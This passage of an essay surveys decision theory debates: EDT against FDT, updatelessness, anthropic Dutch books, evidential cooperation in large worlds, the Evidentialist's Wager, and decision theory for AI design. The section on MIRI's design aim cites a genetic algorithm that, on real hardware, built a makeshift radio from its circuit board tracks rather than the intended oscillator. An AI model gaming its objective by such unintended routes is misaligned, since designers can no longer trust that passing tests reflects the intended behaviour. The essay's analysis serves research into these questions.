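Sunday's bet has an expected value of $1.50, so she takes it. When she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. Since she knows she will choose the same way on both days, she values the second bet at 1/3 × (–$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67. She accepts it and loses $2 overall, however the coin landed. If she had kept the probability of tails at 1/2, the second bet would have been worth –$3.50 and she would have refused it.

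DiGiovanni replies that it matters whether Beauty can commit in advance. If she can, she will see on Sunday that the two bets together guarantee a loss, and will commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she decides only on the second bet when she wakes. She now has reason to think tails is more likely, and he sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday. The guaranteed loss comes from the two bets combined, which she never had the chance to accept or reject together.

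One could object that Beauty doesn't really believe in an update if she commits to ignoring it. He answers that EDT ranks only the available acts, and that a commitment makes some acts unavailable. Her beliefs still guide every decision she has left to make.

He also argues that minimal SSA doesn't always prevent such losses. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer constructed a Dutch book against evidential agents who follow it. The bets rely on situations that differ only in irrelevant details, so the agent makes the same choice in each but counts them as different observations.

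DiGiovanni's own example involves ten people in a room. A fair coin decides whether one of them, chosen at random, receives a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Suppose everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $4 on heads and loses $1 on tails. An agent who sees her red jacket but doesn't update on it still thinks heads is 50% likely. If she cares only about her own winnings, she values the bet at $1.50 and accepts. But before the jackets were handed out, a policy of accepting was worth 0.05 × $4 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.30 to each person. An agent who used SIA would give heads a probability of 1/11 and refuse.

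These examples count against minimal SSA, but not against an agent who follows the policy that looked best at the start. DiGiovanni concedes that he can't prove her wrong if she treats following that policy as a basic principle, but he argues that the Dutch book gives her no independent reason to adopt the principle. He seems right, since a loss spread over Sunday and Monday is a sign of irrationality only if Monday's choice has to fit with Sunday's.

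He also objects to choosing beliefs for the sake of the bets they produce. The double counting disappears if an agent follows CDT or doesn't care what her copies win. If avoiding it were a reason not to update, the probability she should assign to tails would depend on her decision theory and on how altruistic she is. One commenter argued instead that an agent can account for the second awakening on tails by doubling either the probability of tails or the payoff, but that doing both is a mistake. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is a rule about what to believe and EDT a rule about what to do, so one can't substitute for the other.

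### Agents who would modify themselves

Another commenter objected that agents who could modify themselves would stop updating. If an agent expects her future self to act against her present preferences, but can't yet work out which policy to commit to, she does best to make her future self updateless. In time, most agents might descend from agents who had done this, and it would be odd if anthropic updating were correct but almost nobody did it.

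DiGiovanni agreed that the agent should modify herself in this way, but only relative to her beliefs at the time, so she would keep everything she had learned before then. He did not find it odd that most agents would no longer update, since their predecessors had committed them not to, and he was under no such commitment.

The commenter then asked why she should use her present probabilities rather than those she had at fifteen. Suppose she resolves today to use today's probabilities if she ever decides to become updateless. When that day comes, she may reflect that she would have made the same resolution at fifteen if she had known about the idea. DiGiovanni replied that not using the probabilities she had at fifteen would be a mistake only from her earlier self's perspective, which she no longer has.

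An updateless agent keeps acting on whichever probabilities she chooses. In counterfactual mugging, she pays after tails because the predictor would have rewarded her after heads. If the predictor comes back every week and asks for money because of the same coin toss, she keeps paying indefinitely for the sake of an outcome she has long known did not happen.

Her initial probabilities may also leave out possibilities that never occurred to her. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this with the game of Chicken in *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict how she will respond. Her payoff is –10 if they crash and –1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight. If her policy is always to drive on, an ordinary predictor foresees this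 and swerves, and her payoff is 0. But a "crazy" predictor drives on whatever her policy is. If p is the probability of meeting one, always driving on has an expected payoff of –10p, while swerving whenever the opponent drives on has a payoff of –1, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice first considers that predictors might be crazy when she sees her opponent drive on. A "closed-minded" agent keeps to her original policy and may crash. An "open-minded" agent asks what probabilities she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now, and follows the policy that is best under those probabilities. If she would have given crazy predictors a probability of 20%, she swerves. Unlike in ordinary updating, she doesn't treat her opponent's driving on as evidence that he is crazy.

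An ordinary predictor can exploit her open-mindedness by driving on to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and loses 1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define another agent, who returns to her original policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but this agent may crash into a predictor who really is crazy. They show that an agent cannot in general both follow the policy that is best by her revised probabilities and avoid exploitation, and they prefer the agent who is sometimes exploitable. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, they argued that revoking a commitment as she does gives up no expected value, because the new policy is best by the probabilities she now thinks she should have had.

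Their proposal can be combined with EDT or FDT, so it does not settle whether an evidential agent should be updateless. It also weakens the protection updatelessness gives against threats, since a blackmailer might profit by making the agent think of something new. XOR blackmail would still fail, because refusing is the best policy as long as the agent gives termites a probability below 100%.

### Isaacs and Levinstein's torture case

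Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports David Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news, but they wanted an example without a superhuman predictor. In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will release their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light. After tails, it is red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and after heads, these chances are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. After each round, they erase his memory of it. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

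If John doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 90%. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he has already rigged or one that followed a green light, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Paying therefore lowers his probability of torture, and an evidential agent pays if that reduction is worth more to him than the money. But paying doesn't affect the coin, and people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't.

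Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns customers the day before they have a migraine. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings, which makes each warning less alarming. An evidential agent wouldn't pay this fee, since paying wouldn't reduce her risk of migraine. But if she received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee. John pays because his present choice is evidence that he made the same choice before.

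The argument depends on how John updates. Under minimal SSA, he learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once, and the probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays. To avoid this result, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes one light bright and the other dim, so that he never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, the probability of torture is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. He can spend at most $2, so he should pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

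An updateless evidential agent doesn't pay in either version. Before he sees any light, the probability of torture is 50% under both policies, so a policy of paying only costs him money. The bright and dim lights make no difference, because he doesn't use them to rule out any world. An evidential agent who follows minimal SSA does pay in the second version, for much the same reason that Conitzer's Dutch book works against her. So a more cautious rule for anthropic updating isn't enough, and an evidential theorist who wants to avoid paying has to choose without updating first.

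Updatelessness also helps in a milder case, Optional Newcomb, in which experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An ordinary evidential agent pays because she knows that she would take both boxes if she saw what was inside, and that the predictor would have foreseen this. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling, because she is paying to prevent a later choice that she now thinks is bad. An updateless agent doesn't pay, since she would take one box whatever she saw.

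But updateless EDT still counts a policy as evidence about the world. In XOR blackmail and the torture case, a policy is no evidence about the termites or the coin until the agent receives a letter or sees a light. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, the coin is correlated with the agent's choice before she observes anything. If the coin also determines her policy, a policy of one-boxing is conclusive evidence of heads, and an updateless evidential agent who cares about her own winnings still takes one box. Critics who consider this managing the news would therefore still object to updateless EDT.

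## Altruism and cooperation with distant agents

The problems so far could involve an agent with any goals, so they don't explain why several people who wanted to reduce suffering defended EDT. The main connection is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Someone who cares what happens in distant parts of the universe may achieve more there through correlated choices than through anything she can cause, if those places contain many agents who reason like her.

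### From the donation game to the multiverse

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* begins with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5 herself. The players care only about their own money. Each player earns $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 (19 × $2) if all choose C and only $5 if all choose D. The players also learn from the letter that they think alike about odd problems of this kind. A player who treats her own answer as evidence about the others' answers therefore chooses C, which Hofstadter called superrationality.

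Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. But nobody can observe or influence agents in distant parts of the universe, and there may be so many of them that even weak correlations matter. Suppose only 0.01% of these agents are correlated with us, but that they number a billion. If our cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

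He also calculates how far an agent should go in helping others. Imagine n agents with unrelated goals and perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce either b units of value by her own standards or h units for each of k agents picked at random. If they all help others, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from any one choice, so she expects

n × (k/n) × h = k × h

She should therefore help whenever k × h is greater than b. If k is 1, she should promote a stranger's values whenever she can promote them more efficiently than her own.

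Real agents have unequal resources and opportunities. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give everyone the same gain from the compromise. If they favoured their own values instead, each would sometimes keep a benefit for herself when she could have given someone else a slightly larger one, and they would miss some trades. The weights are hard to set because utility functions have no natural common scale. If someone likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla, the formulas 4s + v and 400s + 100v describe her preferences equally well, but in an unweighted sum the second would give her a hundred times as much influence.

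### Why holders of rare values have more to gain

In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world where little of it remains. She can gain 1 more unit by her own standards, or provide 100 units to agents elsewhere who value other things, perhaps by creating a happy society that makes art and does science. Elsewhere, an agent who values art and interesting things may face the opposite choice. Her world has plenty of both, but also a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two agents reason alike, each does better by her own standards when both help each other.

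The same figures show why this exchange is especially attractive to a minority. Suppose that ten civilisations make correlated choices, and that one of them cares about suffering and the other nine about art. Each can give up 1 unit by its own standards to provide 100 by the other side's. If they all do so:

- The suffering reducers give up 1 unit and receive 900, a gain of 899.
- The art lovers together give up 9 units and receive 100, a gain of 91.

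The minority gains more because nine civilisations can help it, while only one can help the majority. If there were more than 100 art-loving civilisations, they would lose from this arrangement and have to ask for better terms. Oesterheld's rule of equal gains would also give the minority less than this arrangement does.

A lone civilisation of art lovers among nine civilisations of suffering reducers would be in the same position, so the advantage comes from having rare values, whatever they are. The agent must also care about what happens far away, because someone who wants only her own comfort gains nothing if a distant civilisation adopts her aims.

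### What the 2017 paper says about EDT, FDT and UDT

Oesterheld did not base his proposal on EDT, although it was later named "evidential cooperation". He describes EDT as the classic rival to CDT, lists FDT, TDT and UDT among the newer alternatives, and writes that superrationality "works in most of them". He therefore takes an "impartial stance" between the theories that allow it. He finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing than those in its favour, but doesn't argue in the paper that EDT is better than FDT.

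Oesterheld also avoids taking sides on medical Newcomb problems. Some people reject superrationality because they think it would commit them to avoiding gum in Yudkowsky's example. He answers that they can cooperate with distant agents and still chew gum, either because they follow a theory such as TDT or because they accept something like the tickle defense.

Oesterheld, however, favours the updateless theories on the question of updating. In a variation on the donation game, a player takes her postcard, marked C, to the post office. A postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and offers her the card back. If she updates on this, her own choice gives her little further evidence about the others, so she switches to D and gets $7 instead of $2. But the postal workers give every player such a prediction, and most players defect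 for the same reason. If they had all committed to C in advance, each would have received $38. Oesterheld recommends reasoning as if one had made such commitments, and names UDT as the most notable theory with this feature. His advice counts against ordinary EDT but is compatible with updateless EDT.

Soares and Fallenstein had shown that an agent who follows causal decision theory and expects to be copied would also commit to cooperating. But this doesn't help with distant agents, because they aren't copies of her future self and her commitment has no effect on them.

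### The Evidentialist's Wager

Even someone who thinks CDT is probably right may have reason to act on these correlations, as MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*. MacAskill, the critic of FDT, came up with the central argument. Oesterheld, Treutlein and Carl Shulman, who are also co-authors, had each discovered it independently. It applies to an altruistic agent who is unsure which theory is correct:

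1. Informed people disagree about decision theory, so she should give EDT at least some credence.
2. The universe is probably big enough to contain many agents who face similar problems and whose choices are correlated with hers. Under EDT, her act is evidence about what they all do, so more is at stake. Under CDT the stakes don't change, because she has no effect on those agents.
3. When she is unsure between theories, she should hedge. If far more is at stake under one theory, and it isn't much less credible than the other, she should choose the option it recommends.
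4. So she should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be right.

In the main example, Moral Newcomb, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. With a near-perfect predictor, an evidential agent expects to save ten lives by taking only box B and one by taking both boxes, a difference of nine. For a causal agent, taking both boxes saves exactly one more life, whatever is in box B.

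Now suppose that N agents, including her, face this choice and almost always choose alike. The difference under EDT becomes 9N lives, while under CDT it is still one. If her credence in EDT is c and her credence in CDT is 1 – c, and she weights the stakes by these credences, she should one-box when

c × 9N > (1 – c) × 1, or c > 1 / (9N + 1)

| Correlated agents (N) | Credence in EDT above which she should one-box |
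|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | About 1.1% |
| 100 | About 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9 million |

The argument requires altruism because an agent who cared only about the patients she treats herself would stay at the 10% threshold no matter how large N was.

MacAskill and colleagues also consider weaker correlations. If the predictor is 99% reliable, the stakes are 8.8 times higher under EDT than under CDT. An agent with only 1% credence in EDT should then one-box if correlated agents multiply EDT's stakes by at least 11.25. If her one-boxing makes each correlated agent 1% more likely to one-box, 1,025 such agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, because by one estimate 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future.

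If more agents tended to do the opposite of what the decision-maker does than to choose as she does, EDT would recommend two-boxing in Moral Newcomb. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason for her to expect this unless she has grounds to think she is unusual. Oesterheld adds that widespread opposition is impossible in a large group, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always choose alike.

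### Objections to hedging and to comparing stakes

The third premise needs support, since one could hold that an agent should follow whichever decision theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which box A is certainly empty and box B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only box B. A causal agent is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, while an evidential agent strongly prefers taking only box B. Someone who is 90% sure of CDT loses nothing by taking only box B, so it seems clear that she should.

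In another of their examples, a book from the year 10,000 reveals the correct decision theory with arguments that convince every reader. An agent who faces Moral Newcomb can pay $5 to read it first. Under either theory, she would do better to save the $5 and act at once. Yet buying the book seems sensible with so many lives at stake, and it makes sense only if she should take her uncertainty about the theories into account.

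But hedging leads to a regress. The agent needs a rule for combining the theories, and she may be uncertain about that rule too, and about how to deal with that uncertainty. One possible rule is to follow the theory she considers most likely, which rules out hedging. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

The agent also needs a common scale to compare nine lives under EDT with one life under CDT. They argue that this is easier than comparing rival moral theories, because EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, but both let the agent decide how valuable each outcome is. A life saved should therefore have the same value under both.

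One could object that this scale is biased towards EDT. A similar objection arises in comparisons of total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the average. If we set the two views' stakes equal in a world with one person, then giving everyone in a world of n people an extra unit of welfare counts n times as much on the total view. Anyone who hedges between the views will nearly always side with total utilitarianism, and some philosophers reject this way of comparing them for that reason.

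MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which correlation lowers the stakes under EDT. Box A contains $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B contains $20,000 for it if a 99% reliable predictor expected one-boxing. The agent's evil twin always chooses as she does, but his boxes contain half as much, and every dollar he receives goes to a cause that cancels a dollar of hers. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $10,000 more than one-boxing. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $4,800 more than two-boxing, down from $9,600 without the twin.

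The example shows that the scale does not always favour EDT. But MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, so an altruist who accepts their scale will still nearly always follow EDT. She could instead scale the theories so that the gap between her two options is the same size under each. She would then one-box only if her credence in EDT were above 50%, however many agents were correlated with her.

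That alternative conflicts with common intuitions about stakes. One-boxing seems right if box B might contain a million doses of the cure and box A holds only a stick of gum, but two-boxing seems right if it guarantees a million doses and the only evidential advantage of one-boxing is an extra stick of gum. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake under EDT. These intuitions support some sensitivity to stakes, but they don't show that distant agents should count in full.

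In an infinite universe, the agent can expect infinitely many doses whether she takes one box or two. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing her options over larger and larger regions around her. This method eventually favours one-boxing given any credence in EDT above zero. But it can rank one world above another just because the same people are in different places, which conflicts with a plausible principle about welfare. They therefore endorse the infinite version of the argument only for people who want to avoid calling many infinite worlds incomparable.

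### Whether this favours EDT over FDT

The wager works equally well for FDT. MacAskill and colleagues say that an altruist who is unsure between CDT and FDT should usually follow FDT because FDT, like EDT, accounts for correlations between decision-makers. EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in Moral Newcomb, so an agent who is unsure between those two doesn't need to hedge in that case.

The definitions of EDT and FDT suggest that they may disagree about agents who are only loosely similar, though neither paper makes this comparison. Both theories take exact copies into account, but an agent's copies generally share her values, so she has little to gain by trading with them. ECL needs agents who reason alike but want different things. Kollin's argument about players who separately approximate one theory suggests that FDT may not take such agents into account if their reasoning is only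 roughly similar.

If a billion agents are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do, an evidential agent expects her cooperation to be accompanied by 10 million extra cooperators. A functional agent expects the same number only if her graph contains arrows from her decision function to their choices. If they resemble her only because similar evolutionary pressures shaped them both, her graph may have no such arrows, in which case she would expect no extra cooperators. She also has to decide whether agents with different utility functions can be running the same decision function. They could be described as running one procedure with different values as inputs, but FDT has no rule for when this description is correct.

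EDT therefore seems to allow more cooperation between agents with different values. One could extend the wager to EDT and FDT, because more is at stake under EDT when only EDT counts the loosely similar agents. But this argument would favour whichever theory counted the most agents, even with no other reason to believe it. Hedging can make it sensible to act on a theory without making the theory more likely to be true.

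Suffering-focused people, like others with rare values, may have a great deal to gain if non-causal decision theories are correct. That is a good motive for studying these theories, but not a reason to believe them. In the example with ten civilisations, a causal theorist can accept all the figures and still deny that the art lovers' 900 units depend on what the suffering reducers do. DiGiovanni argues in comments on an online forum that nobody can choose a decision theory just by asking which one performs best, because it is unclear what it means to perform better under uncertainty.

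### Doubts that ECL can guide action

Someone who accepts a non-causal theory may still find that ECL gives her no reason to change her plans. Oesterheld considered the objection that people are correlated only with near-copies of themselves, who mostly share their values. He was sceptical because agents with almost any values can follow a theory such as EDT.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) takes the objection more seriously. He doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. He sketches a model of decision-making under which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. The Center on Long-Term Risk's website dates the piece 26 December 2025, but he had written an earlier version by 2024.

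Suppose that half of the agents correlated with a suffering reducer share her values, and that every agent faces Oesterheld's choice between 1 unit for its own values and 100 for someone else's. If she cooperates, each agent who shares her values becomes 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate, so her cause loses 0.5 units on average. Each agent with other values becomes only 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate, so her cause gains 0.1 units on average. Her cause therefore loses 0.4 units for each such pair of agents, and a larger universe would multiply the loss. But if agents who shared her values were ten times rarer than the others, her cause would lose only 0.05 units for every 0.1 gained, and cooperation would benefit it. Cooperation is therefore more favorable to her if her values are rare, but rarity may not be enough if her correlation with agents who have other values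 is weak.

Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, gives a detailed argument for a similar conclusion. He wrote it in 2023 and warns that it may not reflect his current views. He accepts that people should in theory take part in ECL. But he thinks it should change the priorities of someone who works on s-risks only if she has enough correlated agents with different values, can find out what those values are and how common they are, and knows how to promote them. He doubts that she can meet the second condition:

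1. When two agents' decisions are correlated, the likeliest explanation is a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or cognitive architecture.
2. A shared origin also tends to give agents similar values.
3. So the agents correlated with her are not representative of cooperators in general, and she can't infer their values from what cooperators usually want.

To support the first premise, he asks whether a person's choice in a prisoner's dilemma after lunch is more likely to match her own choice before lunch or that of a random cooperator elsewhere in the universe. He thinks even her own two choices might differ, since a change of mood could change her beliefs about the correlation.

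The comparison with her earlier self supports the claim that a shared origin strengthens correlation, but not the claim that agents of different origins are uncorrelated. Even very small correlations may matter if such agents are far more numerous, and Buhler acknowledges that the gains could still be large in that case. His point about ignorance is harder to answer, because someone who can't tell what distant agents want may give up part of her own aims without helping anyone.

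Oesterheld had recognised this problem, admitting that people seemed unable to use ECL to decide whether to support, for example, mass surveillance or the death penalty. But he thought that human evolution and cultural history provide weak evidence about what distant agents value, and he recommended measures that many of them would probably welcome, such as promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Buhler quotes, strongly suspected in 2021 that any such efforts based on the understanding at the time would look misguided in hindsight, even if the underlying decision theory proved right.

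Research on ECL continued despite these doubts. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treated ECL as a bargaining problem between agents uncertain about one another's values and circumstances, and thought it could be a crucial consideration for altruists. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists work on ECL as recent as 2025. The Center does not currently prioritize the subject, but that is a decision about how to use its time and leaves open whether EDT is correct.

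## Choosing for oneself or designing an AI

ECL is advice for people who already have goals and want to know how to act on them. MIRI's researchers wanted to know which decision procedure to build into a machine, so they judged theories by how well agents that follow them do. Some of EDT's defenders think no neutral test of this kind exists.

### MIRI's design aim

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of the best available action because they expected very capable AI systems to face situations their programmers had never imagined. Passing tests would not be enough to show that such a system was reliable. They cite a 2002 experiment with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs through variation and selection. In a simulation, it would have evolved an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals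 from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that programmers need to understand why a procedure makes good decisions, and that those who cannot formally define the best decision are probably not ready to write programs that look for it.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an intelligent system may not repair a bad decision theory by itself, because it judges changes to itself by the theory it already follows. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will then pay the $100 million needed to stop it. Before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. It should do so, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code and would leave the agent alone. But a causal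 agent reasons that it can't affect what the researcher concludes from a copy, so it doesn't rewrite itself. Depending on how it draws its causal graph, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, but this example doesn't show it. An evidential agent would treat its decision to rewrite itself as evidence that the copy would do the same, so it would make the change. EDT's instability is clearer in XOR blackmail, where the agent would commit to refusing to pay before the letter arrives but not afterwards.

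### Which theory earns the most

Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by the average utility its followers would get if they faced a problem repeatedly, and they claim that FDT does better than its rivals by this measure. Two of their examples are Parfit's hitchhiker, with a driver who detects lies 99% of the time, and Mechanical Blackmail, in which a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if the agent would pay.

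The table gives average results for five of their problems, with a 99% reliable predictor in both versions of Newcomb's problem and a perfect one in both blackmail cases. The last column, for an updateless evidential agent, is not from their paper.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Updateless EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| **Transparent boxes** | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $990,010 |
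| **Parfit's hitchhiker** | –$990,000 | –$990,000 | –$10,990 | –$10,990 |
| **XOR blackmail** | –$10,000 | –$10,990 | –$10,000 | –$10,000 |
| **Mechanical Blackmail** | –$1,000 | –$1,000 | $0 | $0 |

FDT does at least as well as ordinary CDT and EDT in every row. But updateless EDT does exactly as well as FDT, so these results favour choosing a policy in advance. They give no reason to prefer logical counterfactuals to conditional probabilities.

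An FDT agent can also refuse in Mechanical Blackmail when the blackmailer makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. Above 0.1%, the agent does better to pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares say she pays at 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

Yudkowsky and Soares support their measure with two further arguments. The first is that ordinary evidential and causal agents would commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, so it should also be rational to act as if they had committed. The second is that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold there, although economists usually assume that free information can't make a rational agent worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares think both arguments are persuasive because of the utility at stake. They add that anyone would be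 glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since she would get more of what she wants, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks from her in case she learned the "correct" theory and did worse.

No theory can earn the most in every possible problem. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They had found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, but they could not define fairness precisely. Someone could copy an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a causal agent facing a copy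 of himself, but they had no general way to translate one problem into the other.

*FDT in an evolutionary environment* reports that FDT also does well in more classical problems from game theory, but the winner of a tournament between simulated agents would depend on how often each problem came up. FDT would benefit from many rounds of counterfactual mugging, but not from many rounds of a problem called Procreation. In Procreation, an agent decides whether to have children, which would make her life worse. Her father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. An agent who follows FDT has children anyway, because she might not exist if FDT recommended against it.

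### Whether there is a neutral score

Causal theorists often defend two-boxing by arguing that it dominates one-boxing, since it pays $1,000 more whatever is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every theory of expected utility has its own notion of dominance. Two-boxing dominates if we hold the contents of the box fixed, but the agent does worse by two-boxing if we hold fixed the link between her decision function and the prediction. They conclude that we can't use dominance to choose between theories and should compare how much utility agents get.

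Their critics make the same point about utility. Oesterheld has argued that decision theorists have no agreed way to tell which theory does better even in a single problem, and that finding one may be as hard as settling decision theory itself. To say whether an agent chose well, we have to compare her winnings with what she would have won by choosing differently, and the theories disagree about that. Suppose a two-boxer leaves with $1,000. Evidential and causal theorists agree on all the facts about what happened, but they compare her winnings with different amounts. An evidential theorist points out that one-boxers average $990,000. A causal theorist answers that the opaque box was empty, so she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that one.

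A 2022 reply to the FDT papers goes further, arguing that they compare theories of different kinds. Because FDT treats the agent as an algorithm, a functional agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma counts her twin's choice as her own, which a causal agent does not do. The two theories are in effect describing different problems, so FDT's "win" shows only that it counts more as part of the agent.

The reply illustrates this with an invented "genetic decision theory", which treats everyone with the same genes as a single agent. Its followers cooperate with their identical twins and do better than causal agents who defect against theirs, but nobody would take this as evidence that people are their genes. Similarly, two hedonistic utilitarians who disagree about which beings are conscious will recommend different acts, but this does not show which has the better ethical theory.

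One commenter objected that genetic decision theory is wrong about the world, because identical twins sometimes make different choices. Its followers would lose by cooperating with a twin who follows CDT. The critic accepted this but said it supports the original point. We reject the genetic picture because it makes false predictions, and we should judge the algorithmic picture by its predictions too, before we compare winnings. Garrabrant's other two questions, about counterfactuals and updating, come after that.

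This objection defeats the claim that higher earnings alone establish FDT. It is weaker against someone who thinks cooperating with a twin is obviously right and wants an account of agency that explains why.

### Which agent one would rather build

FDT's supporters can answer that a designer can estimate what several complete agents would each earn in the problems they are likely to meet, and build the one that earns most. She doesn't need to know what a particular two-boxer would have won by taking one box. Soares and Fallenstein reason this way about blackmail. Once a threat has arrived, a causal agent pays, but anyone deciding what to build would prefer an agent that refuses, because blackmailers would leave it alone.

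This is a sensible way to design a machine, but it doesn't show that FDT is the correct theory of rational choice. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that a designer who accepts causal decision theory would also build the agent that refuses blackmail, since her design affects what the blackmailer will do. She can build a machine that takes one box and still believe that a person already facing the boxes should take both. Some researchers therefore think the two sides are mostly answering different questions, namely what makes a choice rational and which procedure works best when we install it.

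The design question isn't entirely neutral either, because choosing what to build can itself be a Newcomb-like problem. Suppose a predictor studied the designer last year, forecast what kind of agent she would build, and filled box B only if it expected a one-boxer. A causal designer sees no benefit in building a one-boxer, because the box is already full or empty. An evidential designer builds one, and so does a functional designer if the forecast depends on her decision function.

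In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) distinguished the decision theory that is right for us from the one we should build into an AI. The two may differ because EDT and CDT both recommend that their followers switch to slightly different theories. He added that designers could let the AI make this change itself, which Soares and Fallenstein considered unsafe.

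### A learner that repeats what worked

Designers don't have to write a decision theory into an AI system. Many systems learn from rewards, and one can ask which theory describes what they learn to do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considered a learner that follows the law of effect, which means that in a Newcomb-like problem it does whatever has brought the highest rewards in past problems with a similar structure. He showed that this leads to EDT. He calls the proof trivial but says people often find the result surprising.

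Suppose that a predictor is right 90% of the time and that the learner has tried each act ten times:

| | Box B full | Box B empty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-box** | 9 rounds at $1,000,000 | 1 round at $0 | $900,000 |
| **Two-box** | 1 round at $1,001,000 | 9 rounds at $1,000 | $101,000 |

The learner takes one box from then on. Its average winnings from each choice equal the conditional expected values that an evidential agent would calculate. The learner never considers what it would have won by taking both boxes in a round where it took one. It could not learn this from experience, which is why Oesterheld calls counterfactuals untestable.

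The example works only under certain conditions:

- The learner must have tried both acts often enough for the averages to be reliable, and the predictor must still work as it did in those rounds.
- The prediction must be correlated with the act in each round, and not only with the learner's general habits. Suppose the predictor knows only that the learner takes one box 90% of the time, and fills box B at random in 90% of rounds. One-boxing then averages $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. If the learner keeps shifting towards whatever has recently paid more, it takes both boxes more and more often, the predictor fills box B less and less often, and the learner ends up with about $1,000 a round.
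- The learner must group its past problems in the right way. With transparent boxes, it might look only at rounds in which it saw a full box. Two-boxing has always paid $1,000 more in those rounds, so it learns to take both boxes, and a reliable predictor stops filling box B. If it compared whole policies across all rounds, it would learn to leave the $1,000 behind.

In a medical Newcomb problem, the result also depends on whose experience the learner uses. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and headaches. The learner has the gene in every round or in none. If it uses only its own history, it finds headaches equally common whether or not it smokes, so it learns to smoke. If it uses records from the whole population, in which smokers have more headaches, it may learn to abstain. The first case resembles the tickle defense, except that the learner's constant genes screen off the act without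 introspection.

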